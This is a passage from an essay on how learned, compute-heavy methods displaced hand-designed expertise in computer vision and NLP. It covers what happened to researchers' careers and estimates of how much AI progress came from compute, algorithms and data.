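Two of these rows contain knowledge that HOG's designers would have recognised. Dalal and Triggs built tolerance of lighting into a formula, whereas AlexNet's designers varied the lighting in the training images so that the network learned to ignore it. Koch and Peterson point out that AlexNet's architecture was almost the same as a 1989 network by Yann LeCun, and consider its use of graphics cards the main innovation. That's a fair description of the overall plan, but Krizhevsky and colleagues write that they couldn't have experimented with such large networks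 using the older kind of unit. They also had to write their own fast code for the graphics cards. AlexNet needed method knowledge and engineering skill that few people had at the time.

The field had been hostile to the idea. In a prologue to a later reprint, the three recall that a leading vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun's group on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says the stigma around deep learning began to fade only after a striking result on a benchmark that everyone understood. Most vision researchers switched to it within a year or two. By 2015, error rates had fallen by another factor of three.

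### From convolutions to transformers

Convolution was the largest piece of visual knowledge left in the design, and in 2020 researchers at Google largely removed it. Their vision transformer cuts a 224 × 224 image into 196 square patches and treats each one like a word in a sentence. Attention can relate any patch to any other from the first layer, and the network learns how the patches are arranged. It did somewhat worse than good convolutional networks when trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, but better after training on about 300 million.

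Convolution was an advantage in that comparison, like the farmer's knowledge of nitrogen, but it isn't clear that it ever became a handicap. In 2023, DeepMind researchers trained convolutional networks on about four billion images and found that the networks matched vision transformers trained with similar amounts of compute. Even so, someone who knew only how to design convolutional layers had lost an advantage. People still had to choose the patch size, the training images and how to alter them.

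### What happened to the researchers

Much of the evidence about individuals is anecdotal. Ross Girshick had helped write the leading HOG-based object detector around 2010. In 2013 he and his colleagues combined an AlexNet-style network with an existing method for proposing which regions of an image to examine, and the result beat the older detectors by a wide margin. In 2015 Girshick and others published a version that learned to propose the regions too. His knowledge of the subject helped him move early, and he kept his position in the field by helping to replace that knowledge with learned methods.

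Some of the researchers who succeeded in speech recognition later left the field. In Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, a colleague recalls that most of Jelinek's IBM group went into "very lucrative" financial engineering. If that's accurate, their statistical skill was worth at least as much in finance as in speech recognition.

The researchers who gained the most standing had worked on neural networks for decades. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *Neurons spike back*, describe how researchers who favoured symbolic rules had long mocked and ostracised them, until large datasets and more computing power revived their approach. Google hired Geoffrey Hinton, Facebook hired LeCun, and the two later shared the Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio. But they are remembered because their unpopular idea eventually worked, and nobody has counted the researchers who persisted just as stubbornly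 with ideas that never did.

The best systematic evidence covers machine learning as a whole. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2025) followed 5,359 researchers who published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences, between 2003 and 2012. They scored how similar each researcher's new papers were to their earlier ones on a scale from 0 to 100, and ranked the new papers by citations against others from the same conference and year. Researchers who applied deep learning to an old problem counted as having moved away from their earlier work.

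After 2012, work that was 10 points more similar to a researcher's past work was associated with a citation rank 1.8 percentile points lower, but with 0.28 more papers a year. The citation penalty was close to zero until 2015 and reached 2.8 points by 2022. The field's move towards more popular topics explained only about a fifth of it. Prolific researchers changed direction least, and each extra paper in the previous year was associated with 3.2 points more similarity. Similarity was much more weakly associated with previous citations.

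These effects are modest. The full model accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in citation rank, and when Bao and colleagues multiplied each person's output by its citation rank, the total still rose with persistence. In a comparison of 926 matched pairs, the more persistent researchers ranked about one point lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The link between persistence and output may also be partly an artefact, because a year with more papers gives a fuller sample of someone's work, which could make that year look more like earlier ones. Persistence seems to have reduced researchers' influence somewhat, but it didn't generally end their careers.

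The study provides little information about those who left. The number of these researchers publishing each year fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015, but some fall was inevitable because everyone in the group had published by 2012. Those who left tended to be more junior, with fewer papers and citations, and conference records don't show whether they were struggling or had taken well-paid jobs in industry. The researchers found no strong evidence that output or citation rank declined with years in the field. In this group, attachment to earlier work was a better warning sign than seniority, which matters for anyone with twenty years of experience.

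### What remains for vision researchers

In early 2026, the researcher Vincent Sitzmann predicted that computer vision may disappear as a separate field, as robots learn to go directly from camera images to actions. *The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026), a reply from a vision laboratory at Brown University, accepts that many tasks the field considered fundamental are turning out to be unnecessary. But it points out that engineers measure objects with cameras, film-makers create images and biologists track animals, and none of this work requires a robot to act.

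Sitzmann considers a 3D model of a scene a hand-crafted representation of the kind Sutton warns against. The Brown essay argues in reply that depth and shape are physical properties, so recording them is more like taking a CT scan than inventing a feature. It also suggests that models may learn more from each example of 3D data. One generator of 3D objects learned from fewer than a million objects, while image generators train on billions of pictures.

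That comparison is weak, because the two kinds of model do different jobs, and some of the essay's other examples had already learned from ordinary images. The laboratory also collects 3D data on hand movements, so it has a stake in the answer. Even so, the essay describes a plausible way for vision expertise to stay valuable. Someone who understands cameras and geometry may no longer design the features, but can still decide what to measure and judge whether the measurements are good.

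### How far the comparison carries

Treating three successes as a law would be risky. Nielsen notes that nobody uses deep learning to build operating systems, and that better algorithms have done more for factoring large numbers than faster hardware has. He also quotes the DeepMind researcher Danilo Rezende, who thinks the bitter lesson applies more where human knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. That fits the history well, because people can recognise a dog or a vowel but can't write down how, whereas the rules of chess are exact and AlphaZero kept them built in.

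Historical patterns have misled people before. In *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011), the language researcher Kenneth Church described his field as alternating between theory and data every couple of decades, and asked whether the 2010s would bring a return to theory. AlexNet, an image-recognition network that learned its features from data, appeared the following year.

Newcomers could also overturn a field more cheaply in 2012 than they can now. AlexNet's two graphics cards, running at full speed for six days, could have done at most about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ calculations. Grok 4's training took roughly 300 million times as many. Three people at a university could therefore prove the experts wrong on a public test, and their rivals could download the code and catch up. Showing that a new method beats today's language models at full scale would cost far more, and companies now publish less about how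 they train their models.

A vision researcher whose knowledge of HOG was no longer an advantage could learn to train neural networks, which few people could do. If coding agents take over that work, retraining may protect a career for less time than it did in 2012.

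## What large language models did to researchers in natural language processing

Natural language processing (NLP), the field that gets computers to work with human language, went through a similar change more recently, and there is much better evidence about the researchers involved. Between 2018 and 2022, general-purpose language models took over most of the tasks for which NLP researchers had been building separate systems. Many researchers lost the topic they worked on, but far fewer seem to have lost their careers.

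### One sentence through the old pipeline

Suppose a newspaper wants a program that reads baseball reports and records which team lost. One report includes the words "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", part of an example analysed in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019). In the mid-2010s, a developer would typically have built a pipeline, a chain of programs that each pass their results to the next.

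| Step | What it does | Result for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenising | Splits the text into words | he, smoked, Toronto, in, the, playoffs |
| Tagging | Labels each word's part of speech | "smoked" is a verb and "Toronto" a proper noun |
| Parsing | Works out the grammatical structure | "Toronto" is the object of "smoked" |
| Entity recognition | Sorts names into types | "Toronto" is a city or a team |
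| Semantic role labelling | Works out who did what to whom | "he" did the smoking, to "Toronto" |
| Coreference resolution | Finds expressions for the same thing | "he" is a player named earlier |

A final model, built for this one task, used these results to decide who had lost.

By then, developers trained most of these programs on examples instead of writing rules. But experts still chose the steps, designed a model for each and labelled the training sentences by hand. Improving a single step could occupy much of a career. One researcher interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) described part-of-speech tagging as a hill that the field had spent about 20 years climbing.

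Mistakes build up in a pipeline. If each of the six steps handles 95 percent of sentences correctly, and the errors are independent, 0.95⁶, or about 74 percent, of sentences get through without a mistake. A later step can't correct an earlier one. The entity recogniser may well label Toronto as a city, because it usually is one, and the strongest clue that it's a team here comes from the next step, which identifies Toronto as the object of "smoked".

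### One model in its place

In October 2018, Google released BERT, a transformer that learned from 3.3 billion words of English, largely by filling in missing words. To build the baseball program with it, a developer would add a small output layer and fine-tune the network on perhaps a few thousand reports that people had labelled with the losing team. The program would no longer need a separate parser. BERT also improved the old steps. He and Choi (2019), in *Establishing Strong Baselines for the New Decade*, used it to tag and parse English and Chinese, and beat the best earlier systems by 2.5 percent on average over 12 datasets.

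Tenney and colleagues tested whether BERT had learned anything like the pipeline. They kept its weights fixed and trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict linguistic labels from its layers. On average, the probes found parts of speech in the earliest layers, then grammatical structure, semantic roles and coreference, which is roughly the pipeline's order. In the baseball sentence, the probes first labelled Toronto as a city. In later layers, after they had labelled Toronto as the thing that got smoked, they changed the first label to an organisation, meaning the team. BERT could therefore revise an early decision using later evidence.

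Tenney and colleagues point out that a probe shows what information a layer contains but not how the network uses it. Still, linguists had evidently chosen sensible categories, just as the designers of SIFT and HOG had been right to start with edges. BERT learned these categories without anyone designing a step for each.

In June 2020, GPT-3 removed the need for thousands of labelled examples as well. A developer could paste in the report, ask which team lost, and perhaps add a few worked examples. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers for an oral history. One of them, Nazneen Rajani, said that with GPT-3 anyone could teach a model a completely new task in three or four lines of ordinary language. GPT-3 wasn't reliable, but it was much better than GPT-2. Yejin Choi, who worked on commonsense knowledge, judged about two thirds of GPT-3's output good, compared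 with almost none of GPT-2's.

### What researchers believed in 2022

Most NLP researchers did not expect scale to be enough. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in the field in May and June 2022, about half a year before ChatGPT. The survey asked them whether they agreed with a series of controversial statements and had them guess how many of their colleagues would agree with each. The main results cover 327 people, about 5 percent of those who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years.

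Only 17 percent of respondents agreed with a strong version of Sutton's lesson, that scaled-up versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important NLP problem this century. Respondents had guessed that 47 percent would agree, the largest gap between predicted and actual agreement in the survey. Half thought that explicit linguistic structure, such as parses, would be necessary for some important problems, and 72 percent thought the field focused too much on scale.

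The survey shows that people with a great deal of domain knowledge still expected that knowledge to matter shortly before much of it stopped giving them an advantage. It doesn't show that the experts were simply wrong, because the statement about scale was extreme, and someone could reject it and still have expected a system like ChatGPT. The sample was also mostly American and academic, and many respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter. Before ChatGPT came out, Liam Dugan, then a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, read the survey at his first conference. He thought the statements sounded like the work of "nutcases" and brushed off the people who believed in scaling.

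Many researchers have changed their work more than their opinion of the models. In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 researchers in NLP and related fields, and only 29 percent considered current systems intelligent.

### Losing a topic

Christopher Callison-Burch, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, got early access to GPT-3 and tried it on the topics of his recent students' dissertations. He thought he could reproduce in a month what had taken a student five years, and he told Quanta Magazine that he'd had a "career-existential crisis". After ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, many more people had the same experience. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI recalled that a lot of the problems researchers were working on disappeared in a day. A week later, someone at EMNLP, a leading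 NLP conference, asked whether it would be the last one.

Rajani worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, where researchers had mostly chosen their own projects. By her account, her manager told her that the company had fired part of the research team and everyone else would have to work on either pretraining language models or training them further to follow instructions.

Doctoral students were in a bad position because they had committed years to one subject and had no tenure. Some formed support groups. Dugan said that students who had already started their dissertations had to change direction sharply, since in many areas there was nothing left to do except apply a language model. Nobody he knew quit, though some began working reluctantly or became cynical. Ray Mooney, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, had a student who considered dropping out to work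 in industry but stayed.

These are edited memories from a small group, mostly at well-known institutions, and they make the change sound more sudden than it was. *Drift Inspector* (Karimov, Ostarkov and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract the claimed contributions of 4,960 EMNLP papers, ignoring topics the abstract mentioned only as background. The table gives the percentage of papers that claimed a contribution to parsing.

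| 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

That is about 38 papers in 2020 and a handful at most in 2025. Seventy percent of the fall had happened by the 2022 conference, whose papers were written before ChatGPT existed. BERT had probably caused much of that decline by making a separate parser unnecessary. Parsing specialists therefore had a few years' warning, but a student who began a five-year doctorate on parsing in 2020 would have finished when almost no one else at EMNLP worked on it.

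The trend is more certain than the exact percentages. The method assigns no topic to over a third of contributions, and that share was higher in 2025, so it may have missed some parsing papers. But when Karimov and colleagues repeated the extraction with a different language model, the 15 topics with the largest changes, including parsing, each moved in the same direction as before.

Other old topics shrank only as a share of the field's papers. At ACL, the field's main conference, *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts about 445 papers on large language models in 2025, after a steep rise that began in 2022. Machine translation levelled off after about 2019, while the number of papers on entity recognition stayed low but steady. *The Rise of AfricaNLP* (2025) found that an older task declined even in languages with little text to train on. Papers on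 part-of-speech tagging for African languages fell from 25 in 2020 to 8 in 2024, while papers on text generation rose from 14 to 40 between 2022 and 2024.

### What people could still use

Knowing how to test a system became more useful. Sam Bowman, then at New York University, checked the results people submitted to a popular set of language tests and noticed that more and more of the improvement came from applying old or simple ideas at a larger scale. That convinced him early on that further scaling would bring much more improvement, and he later joined Anthropic. Julian Michael, the survey's first author, had found the scaling race uninteresting. He moved into AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and ran a safety and evaluation laboratory at the company Scale AI.

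Individual test results go out of date much faster than the skill of testing. In late 2023, Choi showed that the newest GPT models, which seemed good at multiplication, were very bad at it when the numbers had three or four digits. She thought such work was important but didn't want it to be all she did, and by 2025 she was thinking about different problems. Anna Rogers, of the IT University of Copenhagen, considered making another benchmark for GPT-3 but decided it would amount to "product testing for free".

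Work on data gained status. Some researchers told Gururaja and colleagues that the field used to undervalue it, and one said people now "valorized" dataset curation. Engineering skills also remained useful. Beltagy helped build OLMo, a language model whose training data and code are public, and Rajani worked on an open version of ChatGPT, which helped her raise money for a start-up. Julie Kallini, who started her doctorate in 2023, made sure she knew the fundamentals of machine learning well because she thought it unwise to specialise only in what might be a passing trend.

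Her caution was reasonable, since some of the new specialities didn't last long either. Probing BERT was an obvious choice for someone who knew syntax, but *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on what language models know about syntax, found 27 probing studies of BERT-like models in 2022 and only 11 in 2023. The review suggests that researchers had become more aware of the method's limitations after an influential critique.

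Gururaja and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers for about an hour each between November 2022 and May 2023, and the interviews help explain this turnover. Many described a cycle in which an important paper sets off a rush to apply its method to every available task. This work is easy and often highly cited, but other researchers have little respect for it, and it eventually becomes hard to publish. The more interesting work of finding out where the method fails comes later. BERT produced an especially large rush. In 2021, 46.7 percent of papers in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, cited it.

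Shared models and software also made competent work easier. Interviewees said that new students now needed a few weeks to get started instead of six months, and that some could match the best published results within an hour of taking up a problem. Students could therefore get more done in an hour, but building a working system no longer set anyone apart. Vukosi Marivate, of the University of Pretoria, told Quanta that the barrier to entry had become both lower and higher, because researchers need to know less about a network's architecture but need much more computing power.

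### Staying in the field

The best evidence on careers comes from *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026). Jurgens identified 5,403 established authors, each with at least three NLP papers between 2015 and 2020 and at least half of their output in NLP. Of these, 4,181 (77 percent) published on NLP again between 2021 and 2026.

That rules out an exodus in the years just after BERT, but it's weak evidence about ChatGPT's effect, because one paper in 2021 was enough to count as staying. The other 23 percent include people who switched to another subject or took company jobs where they don't publish. Some would have left anyway, and there's no comparable figure for an earlier period.

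Researchers who stayed published about 4 percent of their papers at general machine learning conferences in 2015 and 31 percent in 2025. Over half of the increase came from researchers sending work on the same broad subjects to different conferences, though under a finer classification, those who moved had also changed topics more than those who didn't. The shift to these conferences was about as large among people with more than 15 years in the field as among recent arrivals. Long experience doesn't seem to have stopped people from adapting, which fits what Bao and colleagues found for machine learning as a whole.

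The growth of NLP probably made it easier for researchers to change topics without leaving the field. The main NLP venues published about 975 papers in 2015 and over 8,700 in 2025, according to Jurgens. NLP conferences have also continued, despite fears that they would end. The LINGUIST List (2026) carries a call for papers for ACL's 65th annual meeting, in Kyoto in August 2027, with a special theme on whether language models are making knowledge more uniform.

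Figures on doctoral students cover computing as a whole, so they can only show whether NLP students were entering a shrinking profession. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* reports that new enrolments in computer science doctorates fell 15 percent in 2025 in a group of North American departments that it tracks over time. It lists visa problems among the likely causes, and the decline should not be attributed to language models. Applications rose strongly between 2022 and 2025. The number of doctorates reached a record, and the association reports that 61.4 percent of new PhDs with known jobs went into industry, about the same as in 2020. Companies were also competing for some of them, and Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) describes offers to new graduates at levels normally reserved for directors.

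All this evidence over-represents people who succeeded. Gururaja and colleagues interviewed only researchers with at least three publications, and acknowledge that their sample represents those who persisted. One participant mentioned peers from linguistics departments who had left NLP because its focus on machine learning alienated them, but nobody has counted how many people left for this reason.

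### Whether the field still needs linguists

*Natural Language Processing RELIES on Linguistics* (2024) is the most systematic defence of linguistic expertise. It argues that although language models produce fluent text without any component designed to handle grammar, linguistics still contributes in six areas: labelled datasets and other resources, evaluation, languages with little data, interpretability, explanations of how systems behave, and the study of language itself.

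Evaluation is probably the strongest of these. To test whether a model understands that a verb agrees with its subject, a researcher can use a sentence like "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", where the noun nearest the verb is singular. A model that relies on the nearest noun will give "is" a higher probability than "are", a mistake that ordinary sentences such as "The keys are on the table" would never reveal. Psycholinguists have long designed sentences like this to study people, and *The Grammar of Transformers* describes how researchers adapted their methods for language models. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) similarly says that engineers have largely stopped building linguistic intuitions into their systems, but that linguistic concepts remain crucial for evaluating them.

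Knowledge of particular languages and cultures matters too. After ChatGPT appeared, many people in India planned to let a model work in English and translate its answers. Kalika Bali, of Microsoft Research India, pointed out that a mathematics problem about sharing a key lime pie would confuse most Indian readers even in a perfect Hindi translation, because they wouldn't know what a key lime pie was. Someone has to notice this kind of problem before anyone can fix it, and Bali became much more interested in solving it.

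There is less evidence that linguists are needed to build the best systems. *Findings of the Fourth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (Novák, Konopík and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest to find expressions that refer to the same thing in 17 languages. "Traditional" systems still beat the four entries based on large language models. But such systems usually rely on a pretrained network too, so the result is better evidence for specialised training than for linguistic theory. The organisers also expected large language models to challenge the traditional systems soon, and the models have improved a great deal since.

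Some linguists think this is the wrong comparison. Emily Bender, of the University of Washington, considers the shift towards doing everything with chatbots a dead end. Rogers isn't worried about the field, because she doesn't think anyone has solved language. If they're right, linguists will have plenty to study. But demand has fallen most for their work on parsers and hand-designed features, which made up for what models couldn't learn from data. A well-designed test becomes more valuable as more people use the models, but one linguist's test can serve thousands of developers, so the field may not need many linguists to write tests.

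Academic linguistics isn't a safe place to return to either. profling's *The academic job market in linguistics beyond vibes* counted job advertisements on the LINGUIST List since 2003 and found fewer in 2024–25 than in any other full year. The fall was mainly in academic posts. It began in 2016, before BERT, so language models can't be the original cause. American universities have also been cutting permanent posts more generally.

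Thomas McCoy, who teaches linguistics at Yale, is in a much better position than most people looking for those jobs. He told Quanta Magazine that academics whose work is even loosely related to AI get typecast as AI people. He is happy to work on something so influential, but exploring interesting corners of grammar and human cognition would give him the greatest joy.

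## How much progress came from compute and how much from ideas

GPT-3 made many dissertation topics obsolete partly because it was far larger than earlier language models and partly because it was a transformer, a design then only three years old. If nearly all of its advantage came from size, the people who design and train models may be easier to replace than their reputations suggest. Researchers have tried to separate the contributions of compute and ideas by estimating how much compute new ideas save. Their estimates of the yearly gain range from about 30 percent to sixtyfold, largely because they measure different things.

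### Converting ideas into compute

The unit is again the compute-equivalent gain. If an old method reaches some level of performance with compute C, a new method with a gain of f(C) reaches it with only

C / f(C)

The gain from a method depends on the training compute, C, because the method may save more compute, or less, in a larger training run. Most studies have ignored this and treated the gain as a single number.

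The best-known estimate comes from Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, who analysed hundreds of language models in 2024. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) summarises it this way: methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, while training compute grew about ten-million-fold in roughly a decade. Because the two effects multiply, researchers compare their logarithms. Growth of 22,000 times is 4.3 tenfold steps and growth of ten million times is 7, so ideas would account for 4.3 of the 11.3 steps, or 38 percent.

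Ho has since become less confident in that figure. In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, he points out that the analysis assumed all labs had equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this could badly distort the result, and that the true rate of progress might be up to nine times slower. Ho says the objection could be "quite a devastating rebuttal".

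### Taking a transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the individual ideas behind the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older or simpler version, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss.

| Modern choice | Gain over the older one |
|---|---|
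| Normalising the numbers before each layer's main calculation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU units | 1.17 |
| A newer schedule for lowering the learning rate | under 1.05 |

Multiplying these gains together doesn't give the correct total. When the researchers reversed four changes at once, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, not the 3.55 they would expect from multiplying the separate results. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would perform worse there than in a Model T because the parts around it don't fit, so the test exaggerates how much the modern engine contributed.

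The transformer's predecessor was the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. Together, all the changes the team tested gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, compared with the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying their individual effects. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brings the total to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

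The team found that some gains from better ideas grow with scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, and ten times the compute cut the part of the loss that training can remove by 14.3 percent for LSTMs and 19.3 percent for transformers. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. On these curves, every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the transformer's advantage. An early-style transformer without the later refinements improved by 18.5 percent per tenfold increase, so those refinements barely changed how much transformers gain from added compute.

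The other scale-dependent change is the Chinchilla correction, which moved compute from larger networks to more data. According to a formula from Gundlach and colleagues, the old rule would need only 1.2 times as much compute as the corrected one at 10²⁰ FLOP, but about 18 times as much at 10²⁴ FLOP.

Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the budget they take as typical of notable models in 2023, gives this breakdown:

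| Change | Gain | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better split between network size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

Two changes account for 88 percent of the reconstructed progress on a logarithmic scale. Without them, the total gain would be a factor of 2.6. The whole field's gain over eleven years is smaller than the factor of 10,000 that roon attributes to skill.

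### How much the extrapolation can bear

The largest transformer in these scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the final runs took three days on eight V100 chips. Ho describes the team as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". Even with the curves fixed to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total could range from 485 to 35,860 if the difference between the two slopes is up to 25 percent smaller or larger than measured. Gundlach and colleagues put the total at 6,930, about twice the current figure, in the abstract they presented at ICML in 2026.

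Nobody has spent years learning how to scale LSTMs, as people have with transformers, and better settings might narrow the gap. The Chinchilla calculation also uses DeepMind's original constants, which came from the fit that stopped too early. With the constants Besiroglu and colleagues recovered, the gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP falls from 3.7 to about 2.4. But that hardly affects the overall split, and the two large changes accounted for most of the progress in every variation the team tried.

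The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. In a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, all built to the same design, efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by 63 percent a year because the transformer's advantage keeps widening. Efficiency relative to ordinary transformers doesn't grow at all, since the gain stays at a factor of 2. Someone could mistake the 63 percent figure for evidence of a steady supply of new ideas, even though the design never changed.

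The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks this is roughly what happened. He guesses that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, changes to the core learning method have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. Amodei guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year, which would compound to a factor of 16,000 over seven years. Byrnes finds that unbelievable, though he admits that he has no experience training language models and feels odd correcting someone who has so much. Amodei may also have meant only the recent rate.

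### What 809 models show

Mertens and colleagues approached the question from the other end, by comparing finished models instead of components. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and corrected them for guessing. Their regression is

ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 for a score of 50 percent, about 1 for 73 percent and about 2 for 88 percent. The "period" term captures progress that all developers shared, the "developer" term captures what one company did better or worse than others, and the remainder is specific to the individual model.

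A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79. The compute behind the best model grew about 5,000-fold between the first and last periods, from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. That is 3.7 tenfold steps, which add 0.79 × 3.7 = 2.9. Shared progress had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute, or 0.875 of a tenfold step, and adds 0.7.

| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
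| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 |

In the regression, compute alone would have raised Llama 2's score from 30 percent to 89 percent, and shared progress alone would have raised it to 46 percent. GPT-4.5 actually scored 85 percent, because it did worse than its size would suggest. The claim that compute accounts for 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier is based on the same regression.

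But Mertens and colleagues had to rely on an outside estimate of GPT-4.5's compute. When they left out models with outside estimates, the best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, which used about 80 times the compute of Llama 2. In that comparison, compute adds 1.5 and shared progress still adds 0.7, so the ratio is about two to one instead of four to one. This is only a rough check, because the published components don't add up to the total.

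Below the frontier, ideas mattered more. Among major developers, the compute needed for a score of about 15 percent fell 50-fold, and shared progress and company methods contributed about equally to the drop. Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32 percent of the variation in scores, and 47 percent remains unexplained after also accounting for the date and the developer. The 80 to 90 percent figure applies to the best models, which also have the most compute.

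The developer figures are hard to read as a ranking of talent. Microsoft is estimated to be 61 times as efficient as small developers, and DeepSeek 2.3 times. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are about 10 and 9, but so uncertain that neither company is statistically distinguishable from the small developers. Microsoft is known for its small Phi models, which were trained largely on synthetic text, and that training probably suits a test made of academic questions. The choice of test also affects the gap between a single developer's more and less efficient models, which grows from 41-fold to 186-fold on a set of difficult mathematics problems.

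### Why a share of variance isn't a share of credit

Suppose everyone in a class has the same excellent teacher, and the students who study longest get the best marks. Hours of study may explain 80 percent of the variation in marks, while the teacher explains none of it because they all share one. Yet without the teacher, they might all have failed.

The invention of the transformer can't explain much of the difference between the 809 models in the regression, because the field had largely adopted it before the first of them appeared. The transformer also affects how much models gain from compute. The figure of 0.79 per tenfold increase describes models built with the methods of 2022 to 2025, and if the curves of Gundlach and colleagues are even roughly right, LSTMs would have gained less from the same compute. Part of the gain that the regression attributes to compute therefore also depended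 on the transformer, and there is no unique way to divide this joint effect between the two.

Gains from engineering also get counted as gains from compute. Byrnes imagines a company that uses 60 percent of its chips' theoretical speed. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the figure drops to 40 percent. Its engineers then find a clever way to get back to 60. An outsider would see more compute and no change in efficiency, although without the engineers' work the company would have a third less usable computing power.

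The historical evidence suggests that the credit is very unevenly distributed, but it doesn't show that people were unimportant. The papers that introduced the transformer and Chinchilla have 30 authors between them, and they built on earlier work by others. Most of the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested were worth less than a factor of 1.5, so a typical good idea in this field is small. At the current growth in frontier compute, rivals who never copied such an idea would make up a factor of 1.5 in three months. The large ideas didn't stay exclusive either, since both teams published them.

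### Better data as a source of progress

Many improvements called algorithmic may come from better training text. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that from 2022 to 2024 developers mainly enlarged their models and datasets and improved the data, while architectures and core training methods stayed essentially the same. He saw signs of change in 2025, with new forms of attention and a new optimiser called Muon. Ho finds the argument about data plausible. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so at tenfold progress a year the newer model should be about a million times more efficient, but their designs don't look different enough to explain that gain.

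Patel and Han (2026) tested this directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* by training small models on combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's, and the oldest collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest collection draws on a scrape of the whole web, and its makers trained a program to predict which pages would improve a model. Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy tests rather than by loss, because a model's loss depends on the text used to measure it.

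At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data had the same effect as increasing compute by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better recipes had the same effect as a factor of 3.7. Using the newest recipe with the newest data gave a factor of only about 15, compared with the 44 expected from multiplying the two gains. As with the transformer's components, gains measured separately overstate the combined gain.

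Byrnes's example of nanochat supports the same conclusion. This small language model by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It cost $73 to train, against about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this roughly 600-fold drop could come from multiplying a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from tuning the code to the hardware and 8 from better data. These are guesses chosen to fit the total, but the total is hard to explain without a large contribution from data.

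Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design was unimportant. They think it mainly made more compute usable, by keeping long runs stable and large networks within memory. A small experiment can't show this benefit. It may also exaggerate the value of careful filtering, since a small model has less room for useless text than a large one. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute but hurt once compute was high enough. If gains from data shrink with scale while gains from design grow, the ranking at the frontier could be the reverse of this experiment's.

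The results also depend on the choice of tests. Models trained on the Pile, which includes medical papers, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than models trained on the Reddit-based pages. The tests were mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, so knowledge of medicine, law or programming did little to raise a score. Someone who had built a good dataset for lawyers would have seemed, on these tests, to have done a bad job.

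If Millidge is broadly right, more of the credit belongs to people who select, filter and write training data. Some of them need the domain knowledge that learned features were supposed to replace, because writing a good legal argument or medical explanation requires knowing what one looks like.

### Why estimates for catching up are so high

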